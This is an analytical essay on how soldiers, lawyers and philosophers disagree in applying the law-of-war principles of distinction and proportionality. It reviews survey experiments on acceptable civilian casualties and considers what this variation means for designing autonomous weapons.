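# How combatants and leaders differ in applying moral principles in war, and what this means for machine ethics

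## Which moral principles govern fighting, and where do they leave room for judgement?

Moral principles govern how people fight a war, whether or not the war itself is justified. Combatants may attack enemy combatants but may not aim at civilians. They may attack a military target even if they foresee that civilians will also die, but only up to a point, and they must try to limit those deaths. Force that serves no military purpose is wrong. Armed forces, international lawyers and moral philosophers accept some version of these principles, and a 1977 treaty spells most of them out. Yet soldiers, commanders and political leaders who accept them still judge the same attack differently. This disagreement predates proposals for weapons that choose their own targets, but a designer of such a weapon has to decide whose judgements it should reproduce, and it is not obvious that there is a right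 answer.

### The wording of the rules

Lawyers argue over the text of a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949, published by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) as *Additional Protocol I of 1977* (1977). According to Wikipedia's *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*, 175 states had ratified it by June 2025; the United States had signed without ratifying, and Israel had not signed. Customary law still binds states outside the treaty to its central rules. In *Proportionality in the Conduct of Hostilities*, a Chatham House paper, Gillard (2018) reports general agreement that the rule of proportionality is part of customary law, but not on whether the customary rule matches the treaty word for word.

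Distinction requires that attacks be aimed only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians (Articles 48, 51 and 52). Combatants are, roughly, the members of a party's armed forces other than medical staff and chaplains. Civilians are protected "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities", but the treaty does not define a direct part. Someone who fires a rifle takes a direct part and a cook for the garrison presumably does not, but a driver who brings ammunition to the front is a hard case. If there is doubt about whether a person is a civilian, Article 50 requires the attacker to treat them as one, but it does not specify how much doubt is enough.

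Military necessity requires that force serve a legitimate military purpose and go no further than that purpose needs. This part of the treaty has no separate article on necessity but applies it through other articles, above all Article 52. Under Article 52, an object is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action and its destruction offers "a definite military advantage" in the circumstances of the time. To apply this test, an officer has to forecast what the enemy would do with the object and without it.

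Proportionality limits incidental harm, which is the harm to civilians and civilian objects expected from an attack aimed at a military target. Article 51(5)(b) prohibits an attack if the incidental harm that "may be expected" from it, counting deaths, injuries and damaged property together, "would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated".

Article 57 also requires those who plan or decide upon an attack to take precautions. They must do "everything feasible" to verify the target, choose means and methods that avoid or at least minimise incidental harm, and refrain if they expect the harm to be excessive. They must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. They must warn civilians whom the attack may affect, unless circumstances do not permit it. If they can choose between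 targets of similar military value, they must choose the one that endangers civilians least. Most of the judgement lies in deciding what is "feasible".

### "Excessive" and "clearly excessive"

The founding treaty of the International Criminal Court has a similar but narrower rule. Public.Law's *Rome Statute* makes it a war crime to intentionally launch an attack knowing that it will cause harm "clearly excessive in relation to the concrete and direct overall military advantage anticipated". An attack can therefore break the Protocol without being this crime, either because the harm was excessive but not clearly so, or because the attacker lacked the required knowledge. Gisel's *The Principle of Proportionality in the Rules Governing the Conduct of Hostilities* reports that some twenty military, academic and government experts, meeting in Quebec in 2016, agreed that "excessive" is the standard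 for fighting and that "clearly excessive" is relevant only to criminal law. So a prosecutor's decision not to charge is weak evidence that an attack was proportionate.

A further question is how far civilian harm must outweigh military advantage to count as excessive. Van den Boogaard (2019), in *Proportionality in international humanitarian law*, notes that if "excessive" has its dictionary sense of more than normal, or even extreme, harm slightly greater than the advantage might be allowed. But he argues for tilting the balance towards civilians. He also criticises the view that an attack is excessive only when its disproportion "is not in doubt", since this comes close to reintroducing the requirement that it be "clearly" excessive. The opening post of the *Joint Symposium* on EJIL: Talk!, a blog by international lawyers, finds no indication that the imbalance must be significant. The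 ICRC's 1987 commentary, which Gisel quotes, goes further and says that the interests of civilians should prevail where there is reason to hesitate.

Military manuals do not settle which attacks are proportionate. The examples Gisel collects from them include bombing a refugee camp because the refugees are knitting socks for soldiers (disproportionate) and striking an ammunition dump while a farmer ploughs the next field (proportionate). Both judgements are obvious without a manual. Gillard calls "excessive" a wide but not indeterminate standard, which seems right, but the difficult cases fall within the range it leaves open.

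### The reasonable commander and the rules of engagement

Lawyers assess decisions in that wide middle with the reasonable commander test, which asks what a reasonable, well-informed commander would have decided on the information available at the time. Because the test excludes hindsight, a strike may have been lawful even if it unexpectedly killed forty people, or unlawful even if by luck it killed nobody. Gisel traces the phrase to a committee that in 2000 reviewed NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia for the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia tribunal. The committee conceded that judgements may vary with an officer's doctrine, combat experience, national military history and values, but expected many commanders to agree when harm was clearly disproportionate. Three years later, in the trial of the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, the tribunal worded the standard as "a reasonably well-informed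 person in the circumstances of the actual perpetrator".

The reasonable commander test has known weaknesses. One scholar whom Gisel cites found it unsatisfactory unless lawyers define the commander "in more civilian terms". Experts at the Quebec meeting disagreed over whether the standard is objective, and one said the law would not provide much of a standard if reasonableness were the only criterion. Van den Boogaard is more satisfied with the test. He describes a grid with military advantage on one axis and civilian damage on the other, each graded from marginal to massive. Between the plainly lawful and the plainly unlawful is a zone where reasonable commanders may differ without breaking the rule. The test can therefore show that a decision was unlawful, but not which of the lawful options was correct.

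Rules of engagement are orders about when, where and how a force may use force. They are often stricter than the law, but they cannot permit what it forbids. Soldiers on the ground often use them as their working standard. Gisel reports that the Quebec experts thought infantry more inclined to suspend an attack and report, as their orders provide, than to weigh military advantage against civilian harm themselves. Whoever writes the orders then makes that judgement, and it can change when the orders do. For example, a limit on expected civilian deaths may differ from one war to the next. A commander who sets a low limit is not declaring every strike above it excessive, so Gillard does not treat practice under strict policies as evidence of how states understand the law.

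### A headquarters beside homes

In a hypothetical case, an enemy brigade's staff works from a former school on a residential street. A drone has watched the building for two days, and two conscientious officers must each decide whether to strike it.

The two officers may disagree about what the building is. Article 52 requires them to presume, in case of doubt, that a school or dwelling is in civilian use, and after two days one officer still has doubts while the other has no real doubt. They may also disagree about the people inside. Uniformed staff are combatants, but a civilian technician who keeps the brigade's radios running might be taking a direct part in hostilities, or he might be a civilian with a dangerous job. His death counts as incidental harm only in the second case.

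Both officers must also judge the military advantage. The ICRC's 1987 commentary, as quoted by Gisel, limits this to gaining ground and destroying or weakening enemy forces. A later manual on air and missile warfare includes any consequence that directly helps one's own operations or hinders the enemy's. Several states have also declared that they consider the attack as a whole. On that view, six hours of silence from the brigade's staff may be worth a great deal if the strike is part of an offensive due at dawn, but less by itself. The officers must also guess whether the enemy has a second headquarters ready.

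Civilian harm is no easier to assess, because the rule covers harm that "may be expected", and that phrase can be read in two ways. If the strike will most likely kill two civilians, but there is a one-in-three chance that families are sheltering in the cellar next door and thirty-two people will die, an officer who goes by the likeliest result weighs two deaths against the advantage. An officer who multiplies each result by its probability weighs (2/3 × 2) + (1/3 × 32) = 12. Lawyers disagree about which method is right. In the comments on the EJIL: Talk! post, a reader signing as JS held that the rule concerns the outcome one strongly believes will happen, and said they had never come across the second method in targeting. Gillard replied that all reasonably foreseeable harm counts, but that less likely harm carries less weight. Another commenter, Adil Haque, objected that on JS's view a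 49% chance of grossly excessive harm would not stop an attack. That objection is strong, but the second method is still hard to apply when an officer has ninety seconds to decide.

The duty to take precautions leaves further room for judgement. If an officer struck at night, fewer civilians would be in the street but, as the Quebec experts observed of such cases, fewer of the enemy would be at their desks. A smaller bomb might spare the neighbours but leave half the staff alive. A warning would empty both the houses and the headquarters. The treaty does not specify how much military advantage an officer should give up for a given gain in civilian safety.

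Even if the officers agree on all of that, including the twelve deaths, one may find twelve too many for an attack on a brigade staff and the other may not. The experts in Gisel's report considered a strike expected to kill the leader of the Islamic State group, two junior commanders and about fifteen civilians, and one of them felt that the case had no clear answer. How much trained people disagree about the same case is an empirical question. Finally, a bus may stop outside once the attack is under way. The officers would then have seconds to judge whether it has "become apparent" that the harm would be excessive, and they may disagree about that too.

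Judges have had the same trouble, even with more time to decide. Gisel recounts the trial of the Croatian general Ante Gotovina, in which the tribunal considered artillery fire at an apartment where the Croatian Serb leader Milan Martić was thought to be. The chance of hitting him was very slight. The trial judges accepted that the shelling could disrupt his ability to command, but found the risk to civilians around him excessive. The appeals judges, with two dissenting, overturned the judgment and faulted this finding for lacking a concrete assessment of the military advantage.

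### Kinds of variation

Officers may reach different verdicts on the headquarters for three reasons. They may interpret a principle differently, so that one counts the cellar and the other does not. They may interpret it the same way but apply it with different strictness. For example, both may think twelve deaths too many, but one accepts an optimistic estimate from a single drone image while the other insists on a second pass. Or an officer may disregard the principle, either by ordering a strike he knows is excessive or by never asking whether it is. The officers disagree about what the principle requires only in the first case. Counting strikes or civilian deaths does not distinguish between the three.

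Honest disagreement also needs dividing, into disagreement about facts, about wording and about values. A little notation helps here, provided nobody mistakes it for the law, which has no common scale for lives and advantage. Let *H* be the civilian harm that an officer expects and *A* the military advantage. Let *w* be the weight she gives to harm against advantage, and *k* the degree by which harm must outweigh advantage before she would use the word "excessive". She refuses the attack when

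*wH* > *kA*.

Disagreements about facts concern the sizes of *H* and *A*, while disagreements about wording concern *k* and what counts towards *H* and *A*. If harm is excessive as soon as it outweighs advantage, *k* is 1; if it must outweigh advantage by a wide margin, *k* is higher. Any disagreement left between two people who agree on the facts and the wording is about values, and concerns *w*. But we can infer only the ratio of *w* to *k* from an officer's decisions. An officer who gives civilian lives double weight but reads "excessive" leniently (*w* = 2, *k* = 2) will decide every case the same way as one for whom both are 1. So the largest number of deaths an officer would accept does not, by itself, show whether she disagrees with her colleagues about the meaning of "excessive" or about the value of civilian lives.

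Some differences are random inconsistency rather than disagreement. The same officer might accept ten expected deaths for the headquarters on Monday and only six on Thursday, after a bad night, though nothing she would consider relevant had changed. Averaging over many decisions reduces this inconsistency because it goes both ways, but it does not reduce systematic bias, which pushes in one direction. For example, Gisel reports the Quebec experts' view that commanders may go ahead with a disproportionate strike because of the effort already spent on tracking the target. Anyone can detect inconsistency by giving one officer the same case twice, but calling a steady leaning a bias requires a standard from which it departs. The same experts thought that most commanders require a stronger justification for a strike when they expect children among the dead, although the law gives every civilian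 life equal weight. Gisel's report calls this "instinctive bias", but a moral philosopher might well think the commanders are right to treat children's deaths differently.

### What a machine needs in advance

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Machine ethics is the attempt to make a machine's own choices conform to moral principles. To apply it to autonomous weapons, designers must work out how a weapon should interpret the treaty's terms that leave room for judgement.

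An army can leave "excessive" undefined for a human officer. It trains her on scenarios, gives her orders and a legal adviser, and leaves the rest to her judgement when she faces the target. Nobody, including the officer, needs to know in advance at what number of civilian casualties she would stop, and a reviewer asks afterwards only whether her decision fell within the range where reasonable commanders differ. An autonomous weapon's limit must fall somewhere inside or outside that range, and whatever determines it is already in place when someone switches the weapon on. This could be an explicit casualty limit, a program trained on examples with a limit that no one wrote down, or a strict instruction never to fire when civilians could be near.

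A capable enough machine could perhaps use judgement on the spot, as the officer does, but its makers would still have shaped how it tends to judge through training. Before release, they could test it on the headquarters case a thousand times and count how often it chose to strike. Once they had seen the count, they would have to approve it or change it.

The law also requires some judgements to be made before a weapon is used. Article 36 of the ICRC text obliges a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. This is hard to do for an autonomous weapon without knowing how it would treat people near its target. The duty to cancel an attack that turns out to be excessive also needs planning in advance. Unless someone monitors the attack and can intervene, either the weapon must be able to recognise a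 civilian bus outside a headquarters, or people must restrict its use to places where no such bus will come.

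## How far do trained people disagree about the same attack?

Experiments suggest that trained people disagree a great deal about the same attack. De Wijze, Statman and colleagues (2020), in *Unreliable Protection*, asked academics, military officers and members of the American public to judge the same two attacks. The researchers concluded that neither the academics nor the officers reached reasonable agreement on how many civilian deaths would be too many. Three of them, Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Mandel (2019), published detailed tables in *על הקושי לקבוע מהי פגיעה מידתית באזרחים בעת לחימה*, a Hebrew report for the Israel Democracy Institute.

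The 289 academics came from eleven countries and had published on the morality or law of war. Just under half were American, and 70% said they were qualified to join an official inquiry. The 234 officers came from the United States and Israel in roughly equal numbers. They had served an average of seventeen years, and 62% had combat experience. The 960 laypeople resembled the American population in age, income, education and most other respects.

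### An enemy headquarters and an air base

Each participant read about two attacks in an imaginary war. Country B has invaded country A without justification to annex territory. After two weeks, both sides have lost many soldiers and civilians, and A has slowed the invasion without reversing it. In one scenario, A can bomb B's general staff, which would considerably damage B's ability to run the war. In the other, A can bomb a fairly small air base, one of B's three, to reduce B's air strikes in the area. Both targets are beside a densely populated district, A cannot gain the same advantage in a less harmful way, and the opportunity will probably be gone tomorrow.

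Participants first said whether the target was legitimate, leaving civilian deaths aside. For the headquarters, 97% of officers and 91% of academics said yes, against 74% of laypeople. The figures for the air base were slightly lower in every group. Anyone who accepted the target then chose between four answers:

- the attack is permissible only if it endangers no civilians;
- it is permissible at almost any cost in civilian lives;
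- it is permissible only up to a certain number of civilian deaths, which the participant writes in;
- the participant cannot give a reasoned answer.

The instructions told them to ignore injuries and damage to buildings.

Some participants also read that the army expected about 30 civilians to die, and had to say whether the attack was permissible with that many deaths before giving their own limit. Psychologists call such a figure an anchor, because people tend to give estimates close to a number they have just seen, even an irrelevant one. In other versions, the attack had already happened and had killed 30 people. The researchers also varied which target came first.

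No experiment can check a moral judgement against a known right answer, so the researchers tested whether the judgements were reliable. They looked at agreement (whether people in the same group set similar limits), sensitivity (whether people allowed more deaths for the more valuable target) and resistance to bias (whether the anchor, the order or the tense shifted the answers). They gave agreement the most weight, but noted that experts can agree on a mistake.

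### The spread of the limits

The table shows the limits given by everyone who wrote in a number. The last column is the interquartile range (the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles) divided by the median.

| Target | Group | People | Median limit | 25th to 75th percentile | Range ÷ median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headquarters | Academics | 66 | 125 | 50–500 | 3.6 |
| Headquarters | Officers | 99 | 50 | 30–200 | 3.4 |
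| Headquarters | Laypeople | 196 | 47.5 | 10–100 | 1.9 |
| Air base | Academics | 69 | 50 | 15–100 | 1.7 |
| Air base | Officers | 99 | 50 | 20–100 | 1.6 |
| Air base | Laypeople | 160 | 40 | 12–100 | 2.2 |

If the attack on the headquarters were expected to kill between 30 and 200 civilians, about a quarter or more of these officers would allow it and about a quarter or more would refuse. Two officers picked at random would therefore disagree at least 37.5% of the time (2 × ¼ × ¾), and about half the time if the expected toll were near the median. The same holds for the academics between 50 and 500 deaths. Most of the academics and officers in the table would accept twelve deaths, the figure in the earlier case of the brigade staff, but the target here is a country's general staff, which is more valuable than a brigade's.

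The averages are much less informative than the medians. Officers' limits for the air base averaged 30,888 deaths, with a standard deviation of 301,465. A single officer who wrote three million, in effect choosing "almost any cost", would produce almost exactly these figures if the other 98 averaged about 600.

Statman and colleagues proposed that a group agrees reasonably well if its interquartile range is no larger than its median, which corresponds to 1 or less in the last column. This cut-off is a practical convention, but no group came close to meeting it. On the headquarters, laypeople came closer than academics and officers, which we would not expect if training produced agreement. However, officers agreed most if we instead compare the 75th percentile with the 25th. For the headquarters, the 75th percentile was less than seven times the 25th among officers, and ten times among both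 academics and laypeople.

Many participants are missing from the table because they did not write in a number. For the headquarters, only 23% of the academics, 42% of the officers and 20% of the laypeople did. The others rejected the target, chose one of the extreme answers or gave no figure. Academics and officers chose the extremes less often than laypeople did, which the researchers took as evidence that both groups understood the principle in the abstract. Leaving out the people who would accept no deaths, or almost any number, makes disagreement look smaller than it was. But some participants may have given no figure because they thought, reasonably, that the law contains no such number.

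### Sensitivity and bias

To measure sensitivity, the researchers divided each person's limit for the headquarters by their limit for the air base. The average ratio was clearly above 1 for academics and officers, but not for laypeople. So the trained groups, on average, allowed more deaths for the more valuable target, as the principle requires. However, the officers' median limit was 50 for both targets. Their 75th percentile was 200 for the headquarters and 100 for the air base, so the difference appears mainly among the more permissive officers.

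People can pass this test and still disagree widely. In the earlier notation, an officer refuses an attack when *wH* > *kA*, so the most civilian harm she will accept is *kA*/*w*. Dividing her limit for one target by her limit for the other cancels *k* and *w*, leaving only the ratio of the two military advantages. Two officers who both think the headquarters is worth twice as much as the air base will get the same ratio, even if one sets limits of 20 and 10 and the other 2,000 and 1,000.

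The evidence on bias is weaker than the report's summary of it. The researchers used a statistical model that treats the death toll as rising step by step and estimates how likely people are to stop at each step if they haven't already. A ratio above 1 means people stop sooner and so set lower limits. For people who saw the anchor of 30, the ratio was 1.6 among academics, 1.5 among laypeople and 0.97 among officers. Statman and colleagues write that the anchor influenced academics and laypeople, but given the standard errors, neither estimate reaches conventional statistical significance. Academics also set higher limits when the headquarters came first, and laypeople did so when the attack was in the past, but these effects are also borderline.

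The researchers found no sign of bias among officers. This does not show that officers resist bias better than academics, because the 95% confidence interval for the anchor's effect on officers runs from about 0.5 to 1.8, which includes the estimate for academics. *Proportionality in Public Policy* (Israel Democracy Institute, 2019), a summary of the wider research project by its leaders, describes experts as susceptible to anchoring and order effects without mentioning how uncertain these results are.

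Bias from knowing an attack's outcome would matter most in investigations, where the law requires reviewers to ignore hindsight. Broude and Levy (2019), in *Outcome Bias and Expertise*, designed a separate experiment about such investigations, with laypeople, legal experts and people with field experience as participants.

### Americans, Israelis and others

The Americans' limits varied much more than those of the other participants. For the headquarters, the interquartile range was 950 deaths among American officers and 83 among Israeli officers. It was 935 among American academics and 115 among the other academics. Americans also set higher limits. In the statistical model, an American officer who had not yet stopped was about a quarter as likely as an Israeli officer to stop at any given death toll.

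Groups that give higher numbers usually differ more in absolute terms, so the ratio of range to median is a fairer comparison. Even on that measure, the American officers agreed least about the headquarters, with a ratio of 5.43, and the non-American academics agreed most, with a ratio of 1.15. Together with the ranges, these ratios imply medians of about 175 for the American officers and 100 for the non-American academics. Every national group had a ratio above 1 for both targets, so mixing nationalities cannot be the only reason for the spread in the combined groups.

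In *Study Reveals*, an Israel Democracy Institute article about the experiment, Statman says that Israeli officers are far less tolerant of civilian casualties than "their international counterparts". The experiment supports this only in comparison with American officers, because no other foreign army took part. It cannot show whether doctrine, recent wars or something else produced the difference, because it compared only two armies.

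Combat experience, by contrast, made no notable difference to officers' answers, and academics' answers differed little between law, philosophy and other fields. The result on combat experience is useful because one might expect veterans to share a sense of proportionality that other officers lack. But with only 99 officers giving a number for each target, and limits that varied so widely, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

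### Lawyers judging a targeted killing

In an earlier experiment, Sulitzeanu-Kenan, Kremnitzer and Alon asked 331 Israeli legal experts for verdicts, instead of numbers, on a plan for a targeted killing, meaning a military strike on particular suspected militants (*Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine*, 2016). Half were studying for a master's degree in law. The other half worked in the public or private sector, and the researchers reached them through 25 personal contacts.

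In each of the sixteen versions, an Israeli aircraft would attack two members of the militant group Islamic Jihad. The versions combined four goals with four descriptions of the risk. In the version least favourable to the strike, it punished the men for rocket fire that had injured two civilians, and would hit their car in Gaza City, where the danger to bystanders was considerable. In the most favourable version, the men were commanders about to organise a new attack, nobody could capture them, and they were riding a motorcycle in an unpopulated area.

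Each lawyer read one randomly assigned version and answered four yes-or-no questions: whether the goal was worthy, whether the plan would achieve it, whether it would do so while infringing rights as little as possible, and whether the advantage was proportionate to the harm. Only the fourth question corresponds to the treaty's proportionality rule. Israel's Supreme Court had required more than that rule in a 2006 judgment on targeted killings. The lawyers then rated the plan's proportionality from 1 to 6.

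The table shows how each change affects the probability that a lawyer would judge the plan proportionate. Each row adds one change to the version before it, first for the goal and then for the risk.

| Change to the plan | Effect, in percentage points | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Prevents an attack instead of punishing one | +20.0 | Yes |
| A similar earlier attack killed people instead of injuring them | −1.2 | No |
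| Targets are commanders instead of ordinary members | +7.6 | No |
| Capture is not possible | +13.6 | Borderline |
| Car is outside the city | +23.7 | Yes |
| Motorcycle replaces the car | +1.9 | No |

The lawyers' judgements depended on whether the strike was preventive and whether bystanders were at risk, but showed no sign of depending on how deadly the prevented attack might be. The researchers found this surprising, since the importance of the goal is central to proportionality. They suggest that their wording may be the reason, because someone who knows that rockets land more or less at random might not learn much from an earlier attack's toll about how deadly the next would be.

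Political views made a bigger difference than any single fact. The lawyers placed themselves on a scale from extreme right to extreme left, which in Israel largely tracks how hawkish people are about the conflict with the Arabs. According to *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine*, with the other variables at their averages, the probability of judging the plan proportionate was 90.9% for hawks, 78.1% for the centre and 52.1% for doves. The facts changed hawks' and doves' judgments by similar amounts. The lawyers seem to have started from different positions and adjusted in the same direction, much as the officers in the later experiment set very different limits but usually raised them for the more valuable target.

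These percentages also show that politics cannot account for all the disagreement. Doves were split almost evenly (52.1%), so two doves judging an average version of the plan would reach opposite verdicts about half the time, slightly more often than a hawk and a dove would (48%). Two hawks would differ only 17% of the time.

The political result is a correlation, since nobody can assign political views at random. The researchers call these views legally irrelevant, but hawks may expect such strikes to prevent more attacks than doves expect them to, and that expectation is relevant to a strike's military advantage. The 38.8-point gap between hawks and doves could therefore reflect disagreement about both values and facts. The researchers guess that facts would matter more and politics less in real decisions, though they think the political effect is strong enough to persist.

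The lawyers' approval also depended heavily on which question they answered. On the proportionality question alone, the average probability of approval was 75.9%. It fell to 45.2% when approval required a yes to all four questions. This stricter test did not make the lawyers more responsive to the facts or reduce the influence of their politics. The Israel Democracy Institute reports that in another experiment from the same project, not specifically about war, people protected rights more when the test focused on necessity instead of balancing.

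### How much weight the experiments can bear

The national comparisons rest on small groups. If the 99 officers who gave a limit for the headquarters divided by country as the full sample did, about fifty came from each army. Only about a dozen answers would then lie above the American officers' 75th percentile, so a few different participants could have changed the interquartile range of 950 considerably. The pattern is more trustworthy than the exact figure because it also appears among academics.

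The descriptions also gave little detail. "Considerable" strategic value could mean shortening the war by a day or by a month, and each participant had to guess. Mordechai Kremnitzer, a law professor who comments in the Hebrew report, lists differing estimates of military advantage among the likely sources of disagreement. Sulitzeanu-Kenan told the Israel Democracy Institute that the researchers had hoped experts would supply the coefficient that converts military value into a permissible number of deaths, which is *k*/*w* in the notation above. But we can work it out from an officer's limit only if we know what value she gave to *A*, which the experiment did not establish. We therefore don't know how much of the spread is value disagreement.

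Some of the spread may also be random inconsistency, which the experiment could not measure because each participant judged each attack only once. People may be especially inconsistent when they have to come up with a number without a starting figure, and round limits such as 50, 100 and 500 look more like guesses than calculations.

Neither experiment tested decisions as they are made in a real headquarters, where officers would have rules of engagement, an estimate of the expected harm, a legal adviser, and colleagues who could tell them that their limit was absurd. These would probably narrow the range of decisions within one army. They might narrow the range between armies less, because advisers and rules of engagement also differ between countries.

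The most common objection is that the law doesn't require a number, so an officer could judge particular attacks well without knowing her own limit. Amichai Cohen, another commentator in the Hebrew report, notes a view that the rule mainly requires care, not a numerical limit. The objection has some force against the headquarters experiment, but the 2016 lawyers gave yes-or-no verdicts on a described plan and still disagreed. Some participants in the later experiment were also asked whether an attack expected to kill 30 people was permissible. A full count of their answers would reflect the judgment the law requires more closely than the limits do, but the Hebrew report does not include one.

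De Wijze, Statman and Sulitzeanu-Kenan (2022), three members of the team, argue in *In Bello Proportionality* that the disagreement casts serious doubt on experts' ability to give practical guidance. This seems fair for an attack on the headquarters expected to kill a hundred people, where an officer who asked two colleagues could easily get two different answers. In the Hebrew report, Statman and Sulitzeanu-Kenan maintain that experts can still reliably recognise plainly excessive harm. That may be true, but the expected deaths must be very high before experts agree that they are excessive, since a quarter of the academics who named a limit for the headquarters put it at 500 deaths or more.

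## Why do people read the same principle differently?

Mordechai Kremnitzer, whose reply Statman and colleagues printed with their Hebrew report, found the spread in the experts' limits less alarming on a second look. He attributes it partly to the vagueness of the rule and to people's conflicting moral intuitions about killing bystanders during an attack on a military target. Some oppose any such killing, while others would accept any number of deaths if the expected advantage justified it. He adds that the participants may have formed different estimates of what each attack would achieve.

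In the earlier test for refusing an attack, *wH* > *kA*, vagueness mainly affects *k*, moral intuitions mainly affect *w*, and estimates of the advantage mainly affect *A*. Lawyers could reduce disagreement about *k* by agreeing on a definition, and better intelligence could reduce disagreement about *A*, but neither would change *w*, the weight an officer gives to a stranger's life.

Kremnitzer suggests a remedy for each. He proposes that lawyers adopt a binding interpretation that permits an attack only if its realistic advantage significantly outweighs the harm to civilians, which would push *k* below 1. He considers this stricter and clearer than the present rule, but "significantly" seems about as vague as "excessive". To improve the estimates, he proposes that planners describe the advantage concretely, allow for the tendency to exaggerate it, and express it where possible as lives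 the attack would save on both sides.

He proposes a test for the moral intuitions. An officer imagines that the enemy is attacking her own country for a similar military advantage, and asks how many deaths among her own civilians she would consider justified. If she would allow a hundred enemy civilians to die but only ten of her own, she is discounting foreign lives tenfold. The test exposes that kind of partiality, but it can't settle a dispute between two consistent officers, one of whom would allow ten civilian deaths on either side and the other a hundred, because they disagree partly about principle.

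### One's own soldiers or foreign civilians

One such dispute concerns force protection, which means keeping one's own soldiers safe, sometimes by exposing civilians to more risk. *Proportionality in Military Force at War's Multiple Levels* (Bohrer and Osiel, 2013) describes a division commander ordered to capture a town that contains both enemy fighters and civilians. She can bomb the enemy positions from the air or send infantry from house to house. Bombing is safer for her soldiers but more dangerous for the residents. In an invented example, bombing would kill 40 civilians and 2 soldiers, while a ground assault would kill 10 civilians and 12 soldiers. The assault would then spare 30 civilians, but 10 more soldiers would die.

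Asa Kasher, an Israeli philosopher, and Amos Yadlin, an Israeli general, proposed a code of military ethics that favours the bombing. They argue that a state should put the lives of its own civilians and anyone else under its effective control first, then those of its soldiers, then those of civilians outside its control. They also hold that a state must do its best to limit civilian casualties, but no one can tell from a ranking how many foreign civilians would have to be at risk before that duty outweighed a soldier's safety.

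The philosophers Avishai Margalit and Michael Walzer rejected the code in 2009. As Bohrer and Osiel describe their position, foreign civilians must virtually always come before one's own soldiers, so the commander should send the infantry. David Luban, another critic, counts all lives equally. He too would presumably send the infantry, since that saves 30 lives and loses 10. If bombing killed only five more civilians and saved ten soldiers, counting lives would favour bombing, though Luban argues that in practice protecting one's own soldiers must generally come second.

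The best argument for Kasher and Yadlin's ranking starts from what a state owes its soldiers. *Collateral kids* (Provost and Wijenayake, 2024) quotes their description of a combatant as "a citizen in uniform" who in Israel is often a conscript or a reservist. He didn't give up his right to life when the state called him to serve, and the state needs a compelling reason to endanger him. Bohrer and Osiel explain that, for Kasher and Yadlin, his life is worth no less than a civilian compatriot's when leaders decide whether and how to go to war. A government that sent him into a booby-trapped stairwell to protect people for whom it has no special responsibility would be treating him as expendable.

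The argument shows that a state may have special duties to its own people, but not that it may kill others to fulfil them. A father may pull his own child from a river before a stranger's, but he may not run over a stranger's child while rushing his own to hospital. Margalit and Walzer argue that an army should take as much care around enemy civilians as around its own. If the town's residents were the commander's fellow citizens, held there by the enemy, even Kasher and Yadlin's ranking would put them before her soldiers. So the soldiers' right to life does not by itself rule out a ground assault, since only the residents' nationality, or who controls the town, has changed.

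Margalit and Walzer seem to have the stronger argument here, but if foreign civilians virtually always come first, it is unclear whether the commander should lose fifty soldiers to save one resident. Few armies would fight on those terms, and a state defending itself against an invasion may have to limit its losses to keep an army in the field.

The treaty text does not specify whether the attackers' safety is part of the "military advantage". Australia and New Zealand declared that it is when they ratified the treaty. Provost and Wijenayake report that many practitioners of the law of war have not accepted this idea, fearing that it would erode the protection of civilians. Two officers can therefore agree on all the casualty estimates for the town and still calculate different values of *A*, because only one of them counts the safety of the ten soldiers.

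Ordinary Americans fall somewhere between these philosophers. In *Not Just a War Theory* (2018), the political scientists Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino found that most would risk the deaths of American soldiers to prevent a larger number of foreign civilian deaths, but also found a heavy bias towards protecting American soldiers.

People also disagree about how often commanders must choose between soldiers' lives and civilians' lives. Bohrer and Osiel write that military casualties rose when NATO began relying less heavily on air support in Afghanistan in 2009. A contributor to the defence website War on the Rocks, who worked on the reforms there, says they cut civilian deaths caused by the coalition by 69% by 2012 while protecting its troops. The two claims are hard to test against each other because the coalition also sent more troops and fought more intensively in those years. But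 an officer who believes the second account can support strict limits on air strikes without deciding whose lives to put first.

### Whether both sides have the same right to kill

Walzer also defends the traditional view that soldiers on both sides of a war have the same right to kill each other. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), he argued that political leaders are responsible for starting a war and soldiers only for how they fight it. Soldiers on both sides threaten each other, and most had little say in whether to go to war. On this view, an invader who obeys the rules of war is morally no worse than the defender he shoots at.

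Jeff McMahan, the best-known critic of this view, denies that posing a threat is enough to make someone a permissible target. If a robber opens fire in a bank and a guard shoots back, the robber does not gain a right to kill the guard in self-defence. McMahan thinks soldiers who fight for an unjust cause likewise gain no right to kill those who fight back. They may have excuses, such as conscription, youth or a government that lied to them, but an excuse reduces their blame without making the act right.

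The dispute also affects proportionality. On the traditional view, an invading army's officer weighs civilian deaths against how much a strike advances the invasion. If McMahan is right, advancing an unjust invasion cannot justify killing a bystander. Morally, *A* is then zero or less for almost everything the invading army does, and any civilian death those actions cause is excessive. *A* can still be positive when the defender's officer orders an identical strike.

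Walzer's best reply is that almost every army believes its cause is just, so if soldiers thought a just cause gave them extra rights, both sides would claim those rights. An invader whom everyone already regards as a murderer also has less reason to spare prisoners and civilians. McMahan largely accepts this as a point about law, and does not propose that the law give the two sides different rights at present. But his claim is about what soldiers are morally permitted to do, and the reply does little to refute it. The law is consistent with Walzer's view because, as Provost and Wijenayake note, it does not reduce anyone's protection for having illegally started the conflict.

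Many people's moral judgements do not follow the law here. Sagan and Valentino (2019), in *Just War and Unjust Soldiers*, surveyed 750 American adults, whose answers the polling firm YouGov weighted to match the population. Each person read one of five invented news stories about two countries, Eastland and Westria. In the first, Eastland's volunteer soldiers invade without provocation, occupy 100 square miles and two oil fields, and kill 500 Westrian soldiers at a base. In the second, they make the same assault on the base in a counterattack after Westria has invaded. The third repeats the unprovoked invasion with unwilling conscripts instead of volunteers. The last two repeat the first two, but after taking the base, Eastland's soldiers execute unarmed civilians, mostly the wives and children of Westrian soldiers.

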